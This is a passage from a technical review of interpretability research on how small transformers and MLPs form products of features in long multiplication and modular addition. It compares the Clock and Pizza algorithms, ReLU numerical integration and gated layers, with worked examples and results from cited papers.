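| Further carry | 0.78 | 6.16 | 1.12 |

Without any replacement, the loss was at most 0.002. Qiu and colleagues conclude that each head has its own role and that head 2 is key to digit products. The pattern suggests that the heads are specialised, but their roles are less clearly separated than this conclusion implies. The researchers call the smaller effects minor, although a loss of 1.26 means that the model typically gives the correct digit a probability of only about 28%.

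The largest losses are also difficult to interpret because they reflect more than missing information. A model that guessed among ten digits with equal probability would have a loss of 2.30, so losses above 5 mean that the model was confidently wrong. Replacing a head's output with its average therefore also pushed the later computation toward wrong answers, perhaps by giving the MLP a combination of inputs that never occurs in normal use.

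The experiment also does not show that head 2 multiplies. The head may only supply the digits. If its attention weights do not depend on the digits' values, it can only add their vectors. The MLP would then be the only later part of a one-layer model that could form the product inside the network. In their account of division, Qiu and colleagues describe the MLP as combining the heads' outputs, but their ablations do not test it.

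Satariyan and colleagues used a more targeted intervention to locate the carry. They replaced the residual stream vector at one position with the vector from another problem. The two problems had different carries but, in most cases, the same sum of digit products in the column. When they replaced the vector at the space before the thousands digit, the model wrote the digit implied by the other problem's carry in 46% of cases if the replacement came after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. For the ten-thousands digit, the effect appeared first at the space before the next higher digit and later at the space before the ten-thousands digit itself.

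This is good evidence that the model uses the information at those positions, though the vector could contain the column total with the carry already added. It reveals little about multiplication, because the pairs were matched on the sum that the digit products determine. The model also uses gated SwiGLU layers, so its digit products may come from a different kind of neuron than those in Bai and colleagues' model.

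## Products of sines and cosines in modular addition

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, so 10 + 5 gives 3. Researchers have traced how small transformers form products in more detail for this task than for long multiplication, because it has no columns or carries and they can run a model on every possible pair of inputs. The models multiply sines and cosines of the inputs, partly in attention and partly in ReLU neurons, though researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

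### Why a sum calls for products

An additive model, in which the logit of each answer c is f(a, c) + g(b, c), cannot do modular addition. Summed over all pairs (a, b), the logits of the correct answers have the same total as the logits of the answers that are one too high, because each total includes f(a, c) exactly once for every a and c, and g(b, c) exactly once for every b and c. The correct answer therefore cannot have the highest logit for every pair.

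The model needs a nonlinear step, but not necessarily a product. It could store a and b as plain numbers, add them to get s, and subtract p · (ReLU(s − p + 1) − ReLU(s − p)), which equals p if s is at least p and 0 otherwise. But the remainder is a single number, and the model would need large weights, which training usually penalises, to turn it into a clear choice among p answers.

Researchers have mainly studied models that place the numbers on circles instead. The number a becomes the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the circle goes round as a runs from 0 to p. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the wrap-around is automatic. However, the model stores coordinates, not angles, and the coordinates of the sum are

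cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

On a clock face with k = 1, the number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 5 is at 150°, with coordinates (−0.866, 0.5). The cosine of the sum is 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0. The sine is (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is the position of 3.

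To score a candidate answer c, the model can compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. This takes no further products of features, because c is fixed for each logit:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

In the example, the answer 3 gets a score of 1, and its neighbors 2 and 4 get 0.87.

An additive readout of the two inputs explains none of the variance in cos(w(a + b)). For any fixed a, this wave averages to zero over all b, and the same is true with a and b swapped, so the best additive estimate is zero for every pair. By contrast, an additive readout explains 83% of the variance in the sums of digit products in long multiplication. Modular addition is therefore a much clearer test, because a model that represents cos(w(a + b)) accurately must have combined its inputs non-additively.

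### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, the founding study of such models. The transformer had a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons and no normalisation. Its input was a, b and an equals sign, and it gave its answer at the equals sign. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon memorised these, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

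Nanda and colleagues found that the model used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They call its method Fourier multiplication. The embedding supplies the sines and cosines of a and b at these frequencies, and the attention and MLP layers combine them into sines and cosines of w(a + b). The output weights turn these into cos(w(a + b − c)) for each possible answer c. The model then adds the scores from the five frequencies.

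The model needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990 and the correct answer again scores 1, so the totals are about 0.01 for the wrong answer and 2 for the correct one.

The output weights give strong evidence for this account. The matrix that maps neurons to logits is almost exactly a combination of ten waves in c, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Each wave has a matching direction in neuron activation space. The activations along each direction are close to a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which explains 93% to 98% of their variance. For the cosine direction at frequency 14, the largest terms are 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) and −43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), so the coefficients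 are almost equal and opposite, as the identity requires.

Most individual neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance. Such a polynomial can contain products like cos(wa)cos(wb), but also squares and individual sines and cosines. To test whether the products matter, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the model with approximations and measured the loss.

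| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms of the neurons | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten readout directions of the MLP | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten readout directions | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the model is worse than chance. Keeping only the sum waves makes the model better than the original, so the squares and other leftover terms act as noise. Four more training runs gave the same results, with three or four key frequencies each. These tests establish that the MLP's output contains the products and that the model relies on them, but not which part of the network forms them.

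### What the attention heads multiply

At the equals sign, each head divides nearly all of its attention between a and b. It is therefore the sigmoid head from the section on attention, with a second number in place of the sink. In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues show that the weight on a follows a wave of one frequency. With a suitable starting point on the circle, it is approximately

½ + γ(cos(wa) − cos(wb)),

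and b gets the rest. If v(a) and v(b) are the head's values for the two numbers, its output is

½(v(a) + v(b)) + γ(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(v(a) − v(b)).

The second term contains the products. The softmax is close enough to linear for this formula to work well, although the difference between the two scores ranges from about −5 to 5. Replacing the sigmoid with a straight line even lowered the loss, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

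In two of the four heads, the values consist almost entirely of waves at the same frequency as the attention weight. If v(a) is (cos(wa), sin(wa)), multiplying out the second coordinate gives −γ sin(w(a + b)) and terms that depend on a or b alone. The first coordinate gives −2γ cos(wa)cos(wb), which equals −γ(cos(w(a + b)) + cos(w(a − b))). The head therefore produces one of the two waves the model needs, but mixes the other with an unwanted wave in a − b. Removing the unwanted wave would require the product sin(wa)sin(wb), which the head does not compute.

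The other two heads form no net product. Their attention weights on a add up to almost exactly 1 and their values are nearly identical, so the products cancel and their combined output is v(a) + v(b). Their values contain all five key frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues conclude that the pair only amplifies the embeddings.

| Key frequency | Product formed by attention | Size of the cos(w(a + b)) wave in the MLP's output |
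|---|---|---|
| 14 | None | 44.1 |
| 35 | By one head | 42.2 |
| 41 | None | 44.8 |
| 42 | Cancels between two heads | 66.6 |
| 52 | By one head | 63.0 |

At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the ReLU neurons must form the products themselves, yet the waves there are on average about as large as at the two frequencies where attention helps. Nanda and colleagues do not explain how the neurons form these products. They fit polynomials to the neurons' outputs, but a ReLU neuron does not compute a polynomial, and at these frequencies its input is roughly a sum of one wave in a and one in b. A later analysis describes what the ReLU layer does as a form of numerical integration. Another clue is that, before attention, the residual stream at the equals sign carries the same vector for all inputs. Removing this vector raised the loss to 19.1, probably because the vector acts like a bias, shifting the point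 where each neuron switches on.

### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) renames Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and attributes its multiplication to attention. To find out what a model does when attention can't multiply, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59 with constant attention, which gives every token the same fixed weight. These models also reached 100% accuracy, using an algorithm the paper calls the Pizza.

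The Pizza also places a and b on a circle, but then takes the midpoint of the two points. Its coordinates are

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle whose angle is half that of the sum. It may be on either side of the centre, because cos(w(a − b)/2) can be negative. Absolute values remove this ambiguity, and the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which is off by at most about 0.17, doubles the angle. Subtracting the absolute value of the midpoint's second coordinate from that of its first therefore gives approximately

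|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)).

A similar expression gives the sine. Two ReLU neurons compute an absolute value, so the whole calculation needs only sums and ReLU neurons.

For 10 + 5 on the clock face, the midpoint is (−0.183, −0.183), and the Pizza turns it into (0, 0.26). The direction is correct, but the vector is about a quarter as long as the Clock's (0, 1). For 10 + 4, the two points are opposite each other and the midpoint is the centre, so this circle gives no information about the answer and the model needs other frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings of a Pizza model to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 99.7% with its three main circles.

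The same model had three additional circles with twice the main frequencies, and these contribute without any multiplication. By a standard identity,

½(cos(2wa) + cos(2wb)) = cos(w(a − b))cos(w(a + b)).

The left-hand side is a plain sum, but for nearly opposite points it is close to −cos(w(a + b)), so subtracting it from the output helps where the main circle is weak. When a and b are close together, subtracting it works against the correct answer, but the main circle is strong there. In a model examined after 600 passes through the data, removing one of these circles cut accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, though the circles mattered little by the end of training.

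According to Zhong and colleagues, the main difference between the algorithms is that the Clock requires multiplication and the Pizza requires an absolute value. In terms of the earlier constructions, the Clock multiplies exactly and the Pizza approximately. If the Pizza's neurons squared the midpoint's coordinates instead of taking their absolute values, the output would be exactly cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)). The Pizza is a crude version of this squaring method, much as the signed minimum is a crude version of the squaring method for computing xy. It never multiplies two features directly, but the effect of a on its output still depends on b.

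### The attention-rate experiment

To see when models learn each algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers between the two extremes. They replaced each attention matrix M with

αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. Later papers do not all describe this scale the same way round. In the original definition, α = 1 keeps the learned attention and α = 0 makes attention constant, so the Clock belongs to the high end and the Pizza to the low end. (One sentence in the paper swaps the labels of its two example models, but the measurements leave no doubt about which is which.)

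They distinguished the algorithms with two measures. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b, averaged over many inputs and logits. Distance irrelevance is the average standard deviation of the correct-answer logits among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by their standard deviation over all pairs. A low distance irrelevance means that these logits depend mainly on a − b, as the Pizza's extra factor implies.

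| | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal Pizza | 1 | 0 |
| Constant-attention example | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Learned-attention example | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Ideal Clock | 0 | Undefined (0/0) |

The values for the ideal algorithms follow from their formulas. A Pizza depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so its gradients with respect to them are identical. For the Clock, the cosine similarity between the two gradients is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero. The ideal Clock's correct logits are all equal, so its distance irrelevance is zero divided by zero. The value for a real Clock model therefore reflects how the model departs from the ideal.

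With a residual stream of 128 dimensions, the trained models changed clearly from Pizza to Clock as the attention rate rose. Wider models switched at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than attention, which still assigns only one number to each pair of positions. Even with learned attention (α = 1), they obtained a Pizza at a width of 1,024 after several tries. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern early in training a model with learned attention, but it gradually faded.

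These results cover only models with circular embeddings, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The other models arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those models for later work.

The measures are also only indirect evidence of whether a model multiplies. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a model treats the two embeddings interchangeably. A layer of squaring neurons that read only the sum of the embeddings would have perfectly symmetric gradients, even though squaring produces exact products. Constant attention nearly guarantees high gradient symmetricity because it simply adds the tokens' values together. A Clock-like value of distance irrelevance does not prove that attention multiplies either. Zhong and colleagues trained a network without attention that read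 the two embeddings side by side, and it generally had very high distance irrelevance.

### Whether the two algorithms really differ

Two papers from 2025 with several authors in common challenge the distinction. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) treats the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of one more general algorithm, and compares that algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

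A frequency gives similar partial information. With p = 113, frequency 14 hardly distinguishes answers that are 8 apart, so it gives roughly the remainder after division by 8. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed to identify the answer grows only with the logarithm of p. By their formula, four random frequencies at p = 113 give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other by more than 0.4. With one frequency, the gap is only about 0.0015. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew logarithmically.

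This common description is compatible with real differences between the circuits, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. Their measurements of single neurons are more relevant to multiplication. In one-layer networks of every type they tested, including transformers with learned attention, the input to most neurons was close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are constants. This expression is additive. If it describes a neuron's input fully, attention has contributed no product, and the ReLU has to do all the multiplying.

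In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and reject the distinction. They argue that transformers with constant and learned attention use the same algorithm, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They first prove that if all neurons at one frequency have inputs of the additive form, and their constants for a and b follow the same distribution, these inputs can form only a disc or a torus, not the Clock's circle. The disc corresponds to adding two points on a circle, as in the Pizza, while the torus keeps the two points separate.

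The theorem assumes an additive input, which already rules out the Clock, so the case depends on how well that assumption describes trained models. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed a Clock and a Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had released, looking at one group of neurons with a shared frequency in each. In both models, the neurons' inputs formed a disc, and two dimensions explained over 99% of their variance. The team also trained 703 one-layer networks of each of four types and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. With constant or learned attention, the strongest activations were mostly at or near a = b, and the two distributions were very similar. Networks that read the embeddings side by side had a much wider spread.

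The disc in the released Clock model is the most direct evidence, since Zhong and colleagues used that model as an example, but it covers only one frequency. In Nanda and colleagues' model, attention forms no product at three of the five key frequencies, and their analysis of the heads predicts a disc at those three. Attention in the Clock model could therefore still form products at other frequencies. The location of the strongest activation is an even weaker test, because products that treat a and b alike, such as those in sin(w(a + b)), would usually leave the maximum at a = b.

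Some of the paper's results also count against its strongest claim. Gradient symmetricity separates the two types of transformer fairly well, but not always. The statistical distance between their distributions is 0.78 for symmetricity and about 0.03 for the locations of the strongest activations. An appendix also reports that a few neurons in the learned-attention models respond to a wave in a + b, and describes attention there as a weak nonlinearity. The networks' training settings also differed from those of Zhong and colleagues, which may affect how often attention forms products.

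ReLU neurons appear to form most of the products both in models thought to multiply in attention and in models thought not to multiply, and learned attention adds some at certain frequencies. The evidence therefore undermines a sharp distinction between the two. Zhong and colleagues' formulas still describe a real difference in outputs. After their constant-attention example is reduced to one circle, the Pizza formula explains about 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. To measure attention's share of the products, researchers could compute the non-additive part of each neuron's input at each frequency, remove it, and see how much the loss rises.

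### Turning multiplication into addition

Multiplication modulo a prime number becomes modular addition if we write each number as a power of a suitable base, except zero, which needs separate treatment. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 include all the non-zero numbers: 3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4 and 3⁵ = 5. To multiply 6 by 5, we add their exponents, 3 + 5 = 8, and subtract 6 because the powers repeat every six steps. This gives 3² = 2, which is also the remainder when 30 is divided by 7.

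A transformer can make this change without extra computation, since its embedding is a lookup table and can place each number on a circle according to its exponent. The later layers then have the same task as in modular addition. They still have to compute products, but of sines and cosines of the exponents rather than of the two numbers themselves.

If the modulus n is not prime, some numbers share a factor with it, and multiplying by them loses information. Modulo 15, for instance, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* proposes that models handle such cases by sorting the numbers by their greatest common divisor with n. When no prime divides n more than once, multiplication within each class again amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 15, the class with divisor 3 is {3, 6, 9, 12}, and the successive powers of 3 are 3, 9, 12 and 6. Multiplying by 6 leaves every member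 unchanged, so 6 acts as 1 within the class. Although 4 is outside the class, it multiplies the members exactly as 9 does, so 4 × 3 becomes 3² × 3¹ = 3³, which is 12.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 165 (3 × 5 × 11). After they reordered each divisor class by exponents, a few frequencies explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the embeddings of the five largest classes. For the 80 numbers that share no factor with 165, the model used 8 of 79 available frequencies. One head's attention pattern followed the divisor classes, while the other three heads' patterns also varied within them.

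Waves in the exponents also explained 71% to 99% of the variance in the logits, depending on the class. The fit was best for a class with only two members, where there is little to explain, and worst for the largest class. The researchers have not yet tested the account by changing the model's activations, and they do not explain how the MLP forms the products.

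## Numerical integration in the ReLU layer of a modular addition model

With constant attention, a transformer can only add the vectors for a and b before its MLP layer, so the ReLU neurons have to form all the products that modular addition needs. Zhong and colleagues ran their model on every pair of inputs to find what this layer outputs, but this did not explain how the neurons produce it. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, and the total area gives the wave in a + b − c that the model needs.

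### What each neuron reads and writes

Yip and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, with a 128-dimensional residual stream, four heads and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained on 80% of the pairs, and after 10,000 passes the models were 100% accurate on all pairs. The model they analysed most closely had four key frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22.

Almost every neuron works mainly at one frequency. For most neurons, a single frequency explains over 96% of the variance in the input and over 98% of the variance in the output weights, and the two frequencies nearly always match. With w = 2πk/59 as before, the neuron's input is roughly a multiple of

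½cos(wa + φ) + ½cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(s + φ),

where s = w(a + b)/2. The phase φ differs between neurons but is the same for a and b, because the model adds their vectors before any neuron reads them.

The neuron's output weight for answer c is roughly a multiple of cos(wc + 2φ), so the output phase is twice the input phase. At frequency 12, this relation holds with an R² above 0.99.

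Doubling φ makes the output weights of the most active neuron peak at the correct answer. If cos(w(a − b)/2) is positive, the most active neuron has φ = −s, and its output weights peak where wc = 2s, which is at c = a + b. If the factor is negative, the most active neuron has φ = π − s. Doubling turns the extra π into 2π, a full circle, so the output weights peak at the same answer.

### From a sum to an integral

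Neurons with other phases are also active, and many of them vote for wrong answers. These votes cancel if the phases cover the circle evenly. Leaving aside the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), the sum over many such neurons approximates an integral over all phases from −π to π:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Fourier series of a rectified cosine shows where this result comes from:

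ReLU(cos t) = 1/π + ½cos t + (2/(3π))cos 2t − (2/(15π))cos 4t + …

With t = s + φ, the term in cos 2t changes with φ at the same rate as the output weight cos(wc + 2φ). The product of these two cosines integrates to π cos(2s − wc), and multiplying by 2/(3π) gives the coefficient 2/3. The other terms change at different rates, so their products with the output weight integrate to zero over the circle. The layer therefore keeps only the second harmonic, the part of each neuron's response that oscillates twice as fast as its input.

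Even a sum over a few neurons is close to the integral. With five neurons at phases of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, and s = 0, the neuron outputs are 1, 0.309, 0, 0 and 0.309. For the correct answer, the output weights of the three active neurons are 1, −0.809 and −0.809, so their weighted outputs sum to 0.5, compared with the 0.531 predicted from the integral. For other values of s, this sum ranges from 6% below the prediction to 11% above it.

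### Why the result is not a pure product

The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) does not disappear, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The contribution of one frequency to the logit of c is therefore proportional to

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Pizza formula. The absolute value appears because a negative factor flips the sign of cos(s + φ), and this changes only the term ½cos t, which cancels anyway.

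With squaring neurons, the factor is squared instead, and the result splits neatly into a product and an additive part:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c)).

The last two terms each depend on only one input. They correspond to the x² and y² terms that other neurons have to cancel when a layer computes xy by squaring. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) shows that if a network of squaring neurons uses all the frequencies equally, these terms produce false peaks at the answers 2a and 2b. When a and b differ, each false peak is half as high as the peak at the correct answer, so the model still gets the sum right.

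The ReLU version has almost the same composition. In the Fourier series of the Pizza formula, the wave in a + b − c accounts for about 81% of the variance, terms in 2a − c and 2b − c for 18%, and more complicated waves, such as one in 3a − b − c, for 1%. So nearly all of the interaction between a and b is of the required kind, and most of the error is additive.

### Separate phases remove the extra factor

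A network can avoid the extra factor if its neurons read a and b separately. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down the weights of such a network, with a single layer of squaring neurons and no attention. Each neuron has one phase for a, φ₁, and another for b, φ₂. Squaring its input gives

(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))² = 1 + ½cos(2wa + 2φ₁) + ½cos(2wb + 2φ₂) + cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

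The output weights have the phase φ₁ + φ₂, which matches only the wave in a + b. If φ₁ and φ₂ are random and independent, the other terms average out over many neurons, leaving only cos(w(a + b − c)). If the two phases are equal, 2φ₁, 2φ₂ and φ₁ + φ₂ are all the same, so the terms in 2a and 2b also remain.

Gromov notes that the same weights work with ReLU, though they need more neurons. The integral account explains why the extra factor also disappears with ReLU. With separate phases, the factor becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2 + δ)|, where δ is half the difference between φ₁ and φ₂. Its average over all δ is 2/π for any a and b, so a very wide ReLU network can compute the product wave without any dependence on a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report the same contrast in trained networks, where the dependence on a − b appeared in those that added the two embeddings first but not in those that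 received them side by side.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) measured how many neurons such constructions need for addition modulo 97. The input weights were either cosines or square waves, which switch between −1 and 1.

| Neurons | Squaring, cosine inputs | ReLU, cosine inputs | ReLU, square-wave inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% | 44.5% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
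| 256 | 100% | 97.9% | 98.5% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |

Swaroop also trained ReLU networks with 256 neurons on this task and found that their input weights were close to square waves. In neurons with a clear frequency, the output phase was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases.

A square wave turns each input into an on/off feature, which makes multiplication easy for a ReLU neuron. If A and B are each −1 or 1, then

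ReLU(A + B) = ½(1 + A + B + AB),

so the neuron is on only when both features are on, and its output contains their exact product. The product of two square waves includes the product of the cosines at their basic frequency, and averaging over phases removes most of the rest. These networks appear to build a product of graded waves from many conjunctions.

### How well trained transformers fit the account

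Yip and colleagues compared the sum over the trained neurons with the integral, using the actual phases and weights. They first split the ReLU into two halves,

ReLU(x) = ½|x| + ½x,

and tested only the absolute-value half, because the linear half contributes nothing to the integral. They measured errors relative to the average size of the integral, so an error of 1 is no better than always predicting zero.

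| Key frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven upper bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Yip and colleagues computed the bounds from the weights alone, without the check of every input that gave the actual errors. They sorted the neurons by phase and gave each one a rectangle whose width depends on its weights. The curve's slope is at most 2, which limits how far the curve can depart from each rectangle. They then added an allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons.

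The bounds show that the account describes something real about the weights, but they are at least ten times larger than the actual errors. They also don't prove that the model adds correctly, because they leave out the neurons' biases, the linear half of the ReLU and the path around the MLP layer.

The small actual errors are somewhat surprising, because the phases are not very evenly spaced. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighboring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, and the two numbers would be about equal if the phases were random. But about 116 neurons with random phases and equal weights would typically give an error of around 30%, rather than the actual 5%. The trained phases and weights must therefore balance each other in a way that the mean and standard deviation of the gaps do not capture. Yip and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand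 this.

The Fourier series suggests that training needs to bring the weighted averages of the sines and cosines of 2φ, 4φ and a few other multiples close to zero, so that the unwanted terms cancel. This does not require even gaps. He et al. measured such averages, up to 4φ, in a ReLU network trained on addition modulo 23, and all were close to zero.

The account fits some training runs better than others. Of 151 models trained with different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all neurons, and another 27 had fewer than ten mismatches among their 512 neurons. Yip and colleagues found that phase doubling held with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency in 78 of the 100 fully matched models. Across those 100 models, the integration error was below 0.1 in 295 of 358 combinations of model and frequency (82%). The 78 models that passed the phase test are 52% of all 151,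 so the evidence is strong for about half of the models and incomplete for the rest.

In 54 of the 100 models, the standard deviation of the gaps between phases was smaller than their mean. Yip and colleagues take this as a sign that the phases are roughly evenly spaced, but the evidence is weak because random phases would pass the test about half the time.

### Tests of the second harmonic

If the layer relies on the second harmonic, a trained network should keep working with any activation function that produces one. He et al. tested this directly by replacing the activation function in their trained ReLU network without any further training.

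| Replacement for ReLU | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| \|x\|, x², x⁴, x⁸ | 100% |
| eˣ, log(1 + e²ˣ) | 100% |
| x | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.6% |

Guessing would give 4.3%. The functions that fail are the ones with no second harmonic, since x gives only cos t, and x³ gives only cos t and cos 3t. This is stronger evidence than a match between phases, because the experiment changes the computation and the account predicts which changes will break it. The network had no attention layer and was trained on all pairs, so the experiment supports the account of the neurons but does not test generalisation to new pairs.

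The training process also explains phase doubling. When the initial weights are small, the frequencies in a neuron grow almost independently. He et al. prove for squaring neurons that the difference between the output phase and twice the input phase shrinks towards zero, and that the frequency that starts strongest and best aligned eventually dominates the neuron.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao et al., 2026) derives a similar result from the statistics of the training data, without assuming that waves matter. In its equations for networks that read a and b separately, the wave in each set of weights grows in proportion to the product of the waves in the other two. This growth is also proportional to the curvature of the activation function at zero, which is the same property that lets the neurons form products. The equations require a smooth activation such as GELU and describe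 only early training.

The neurons can also do the multiplication in a transformer with learned attention. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a model that adds constants and variables. It reports that adding the attention values of two constants and feeding the sum directly into the second-layer MLP gave the right answer for 99.94% of pairs. The input was purely additive, so the MLP's neurons must have computed the products. This result alone does not show that they do so by integrating over phases.

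### Why the logits look like a product

The integral account predicts that the logits follow the Pizza formula, but in the main model the Clock formula, cos(w(a + b − c)), fits them better. Yip and colleagues resolved this discrepancy by analyzing the absolute-value half of the ReLU separately.

| | R² for the Clock formula | R² for the Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| Whole logits | 0.98 | 0.86 |
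| Absolute-value half of the ReLU only | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The two formulas are strongly correlated, so these figures are easy to misread. At a single frequency, a perfect Pizza would fit the Clock formula with an R² of 0.81, and a perfect Clock would fit the Pizza formula equally well. An R² of 0.86 for the Pizza formula is therefore only slightly higher than a model with no Pizza-like behaviour would achieve.

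The absolute-value half behaves as predicted, so the difference must come from the linear half. (An appendix of the paper swaps the integrals of the two halves, but the main text has them right.) The linear half contributes because the neurons also carry a weak second wave. In about 84% of neurons across the seeds, the second-strongest frequency is twice the main one, and its phase is about 2φ + π.

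This second wave already changes with φ at the same rate as the output weights, so it needs no ReLU to reach the output. If it is β times as strong as the main wave, it adds approximately

−(π/2)β · cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

to the same total in which the main wave contributes (2/3)|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)). Like the extra circles in Zhong and colleagues' model, the second wave helps where the main one fails.

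A strength of β = 0.18 removes nearly all of the additive error:

| w(a − b)/2 | Strength of the wave in a + b − c, main wave only | With a second wave of β = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 45° | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 60° | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.28 |

With this second wave, the output would fit the Clock formula with an R² of about 0.99, close to the measured 0.98. The wave would account for about 3% of the variance in a neuron's input, which is consistent with the finding that the main frequency explains over 96% of it in most neurons.

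By the identity given for those circles in the previous section, the correction is purely additive. A hand-built network in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) uses the same correction. It relies on the exact identity

cos(w(a + b)) = ½[(cos(wa) + cos(wb))² − (sin(wa) + sin(wb))² − cos(2wa) − cos(2wb)],

and approximates each square with eight ReLU neurons, as in the single-layer construction described earlier. The last two terms are waves of twice the main frequency with a minus sign, which is what a phase shift of π produces. The trained transformer seems to have found a rougher version of this formula, in which absolute values take the place of the squares.

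The Clock formula can therefore fit the logits with an R² of 0.98 even if the model does not multiply sines and cosines exactly. On ordinary inputs, an attention head that multiplies, a layer of squaring neurons and a ReLU layer with an additive correction can all produce nearly the same logits. Changing the activations can distinguish them. Doubling the vectors for both a and b just before the MLP layer would quadruple exact products computed there, but would only about double the output of these ReLU neurons.

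## Layers that multiply by design: bilinear and gated MLPs

The modular addition model spreads each product wave over more than a hundred ReLU neurons, because a ReLU neuron responds only to a sum. In a bilinear layer, one hidden unit computes xy exactly, and researchers can read directly from the weights every product that the layer forms. Most deployed language models instead use gated linear units (GLUs) with a nonlinear gate. Two of these units together can still compute xy exactly, but researchers can no longer read the products from the weights in the same simple way.

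### Exact products from gated units

For an input vector h, a GLU layer computes

P((Wh) ⊙ σ(Vh)),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If w and v are the rows of W and V that belong to one hidden unit, that unit outputs (w · h) σ(v · h). The factor σ(v · h) is the gate, and the matrix P combines the outputs of all the units.

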